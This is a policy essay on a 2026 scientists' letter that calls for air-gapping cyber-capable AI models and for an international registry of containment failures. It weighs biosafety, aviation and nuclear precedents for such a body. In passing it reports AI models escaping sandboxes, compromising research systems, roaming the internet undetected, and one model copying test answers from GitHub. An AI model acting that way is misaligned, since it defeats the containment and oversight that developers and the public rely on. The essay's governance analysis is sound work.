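On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The list had 499 names six days later, by the count in InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the three recommendations:

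- Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should contain them much more securely, and should begin by air gapping them, which means cutting them off from outside networks.
- A new international body should standardise safer ways of giving models outside access, and should record containment failures.
- Organisations must report those failures to the body, and the public should eventually see them.

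*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) calls the body a regulator, but the recommendations don't mention any power to fine a company or stop its work. Toby Walsh, an Australian signatory, compares the idea to independent investigation of air accidents, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. According to the news site Arab48, he also thinks countries can share reports without adopting identical rules. One registry could then serve many national regulators.

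Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the call for international oversight. He regards the recent incidents as mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A badly built test site needs better containment regardless of who is right about the larger dangers.

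The proposal involves three functions, and a different precedent suits each. Biosafety is the obvious precedent for **containment**. Its levels worked where people could roughly rate a hazard in advance, the barriers held, and someone could punish laboratories that ignored the rules. Testers can partly meet the first condition by checking whether a model finds and exploits software flaws. The second is harder because, unlike a microbe, a model that is good at breaking software may be able to find and exploit flaws in its own sandbox, the restricted environment meant to hold it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company's models circumvented controls intended to isolate them and compromised its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An air gap is closer to a laboratory wall than a software sandbox is, so the signatories chose the right default.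 The proposal doesn't meet the third condition, because the body it would create can't punish anyone.

Aviation is the natural precedent for **reporting**, but its approach assumes that people notice when something goes wrong, as a pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually does. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says that OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. InfoCom reports that Anthropic found three break-ins only when it went back through more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of the affected companies learned of the intrusions from Anthropic. A duty to report would therefore achieve little without a duty to keep logs and search them. Existing incident counts can't replace those searches. Zeng and colleagues cite an OECD monitor whose tally of AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900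 in 2024, but the monitor relies on news stories, so it can't count break-ins that nobody has discovered.

The three recommendations don't provide for inspectors, but without access to companies, the body couldn't tell a careful company from a secretive one. Nuclear-style inspectors could check a company's list of test runs against independent evidence, such as power use and network traffic. This would require the companies' consent, which is missing. States admit nuclear inspectors partly in return for civilian technology, and the signatories offer companies nothing comparable. A government could require companies to admit inspectors if they want to sell to its agencies.

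The table gives the results of steps four and five.

| Function | Keep | Leave behind | What would end the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Precautions that rise with the hazard and are in place before work starts | Fixed lists of organisms and the protection each needs | Developers can't train useful agents offline |
| Reporting | Confidential accounts from staff, held by people who can't punish them | Reliance on the crew to notice | Models can erase or falsify the logs |
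| Access | Checks of records against independent measurements; visits at short notice | Referral to the Security Council; exemptions for the leading powers | Dangerous agents can run on a few hidden chips |

### Where borrowed rules clash

Mechanisms from different institutions can undermine one another. The signatories want incidents reported "for both learning and accountability purposes", but in aviation's confidential reporting system, people admit mistakes because they are promised they won't be punished. A company that must report its own violations, and can be punished for them, has a reason to keep quiet.

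European aviation law combines mandatory reporting with protection for the people who report. Since 2015 pilots, mechanics and controllers have had to report certain serious occurrences within 72 hours. The law protects them from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for deliberate misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk. An AI registry could follow this model with two channels. The company would have to report the basic facts by a deadline, and regulators could use that report against it. Engineers would explain what happened in confidence to investigators with no power to punish, and neither their employer nor the regulator could use their accounts against them.

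The company also has to lose more by hiding a failure than by admitting it. If *R* is the penalty for a failure it reports and *p* is the chance that someone discovers a hidden one, the penalty for hiding a failure has to satisfy:

penalty for hiding > *R* ÷ *p*

Suppose a reported failure costs a company $10 million and outsiders discover one in five hidden failures. The penalty for hiding a failure must then exceed $50 million to make reporting cheaper on average. If inspectors raise the chance of discovery to one in two, the penalty only has to exceed $20 million. Inspection and reporting therefore support each other, even though they come from different institutions.

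Publication conflicts with security because a full account of an escape might include a working attack on software that other people still use. Klein and Patrick note that ICAO publishes the results of its safety audits but shares security audits only among member states. The AI body could similarly announce an incident at once and withhold the technical details until the affected firms had repaired the fault. It would need a deadline for releasing those details, or they might never be published. Security researchers often allow 90 days before publishing.

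Inspectors can also weaken the containment they came to check, because any laptop they bring in could carry data across the air gap. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, probably got in on a USB drive. Inspectors could use equipment that never leaves the site and send their results out through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction.

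The last conflict is between writing standards and investigating failures. The signatories would give both jobs to one body, so it would be judging its own work if a laboratory followed the standard and a model still escaped. This could easily happen. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a sandbox based on a testing framework from Britain's AISI and copied answers from GitHub, according to InfoCom. American air accident investigators have been fully independent of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, since 1975. AI investigators could likewise answer to a separate board, even if they shared a registry with the people who write the standards.

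### Picking whatever fits

A sceptic could say that using several precedents together makes cherry-picking easier. With six to choose from, a designer can find support for almost any rule, and following five steps may only make the choice look rigorous.

Two requirements would help. For each function, the designer should describe a case in which the chosen precedent failed, and name another precedent that was rejected, with the reason. For the scientists' proposal, the answers might look like this:

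| Function | A failure of the chosen precedent | A rejected precedent, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Pirbright, 2007 | Open-source software, because the repair comes after an outsider has suffered the attack |
| Reporting | American Airlines, 2008 | Data-breach laws, because they mostly apply when someone obtains personal data |
| Access | Iraq before 1991 | Missile treaties that rely on satellites, because a satellite can't see what a chip is computing |

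Past failures can improve the design of a containment standard. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a high-security site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains that a government-funded institute shared with a vaccine company. People there had known the pipes needed work but hadn't agreed on who would pay. Anthropic's break-ins also involved shared facilities, since a testing partner's system had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. The standard should therefore assign responsibility for equipment that two organisations use.

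In 2008 American Airlines and its pilots' union let a safety reporting programme lapse because they couldn't agree on protection from discipline for pilots who filed reports. They revived it the next year. The law should protect people who report to an AI registry before the registry opens, so that a dispute at one company can't shut it down.

These requirements won't stop a determined advocate, who can choose a feeble alternative to reject. They do give critics something specific to attack.

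The case for the whole procedure rests on argument, since none of the comparisons by Vermeer, Ho and colleagues, Wasil and colleagues or Microsoft tests whether institutions designed this way work better than others. A fair test would be difficult with so few institutions to observe. Forecasting research offers some indirect support. In 2007 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, barely better than chance. When experts listed similar cases, rated how similar they were and matched their outcomes to the new situation, 46% of the resulting forecasts were right. The figure was 60% among experts who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, though those experts may have known more to begin with. Predictions about how a dispute ends are also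 much easier to score than designs for an inspectorate.
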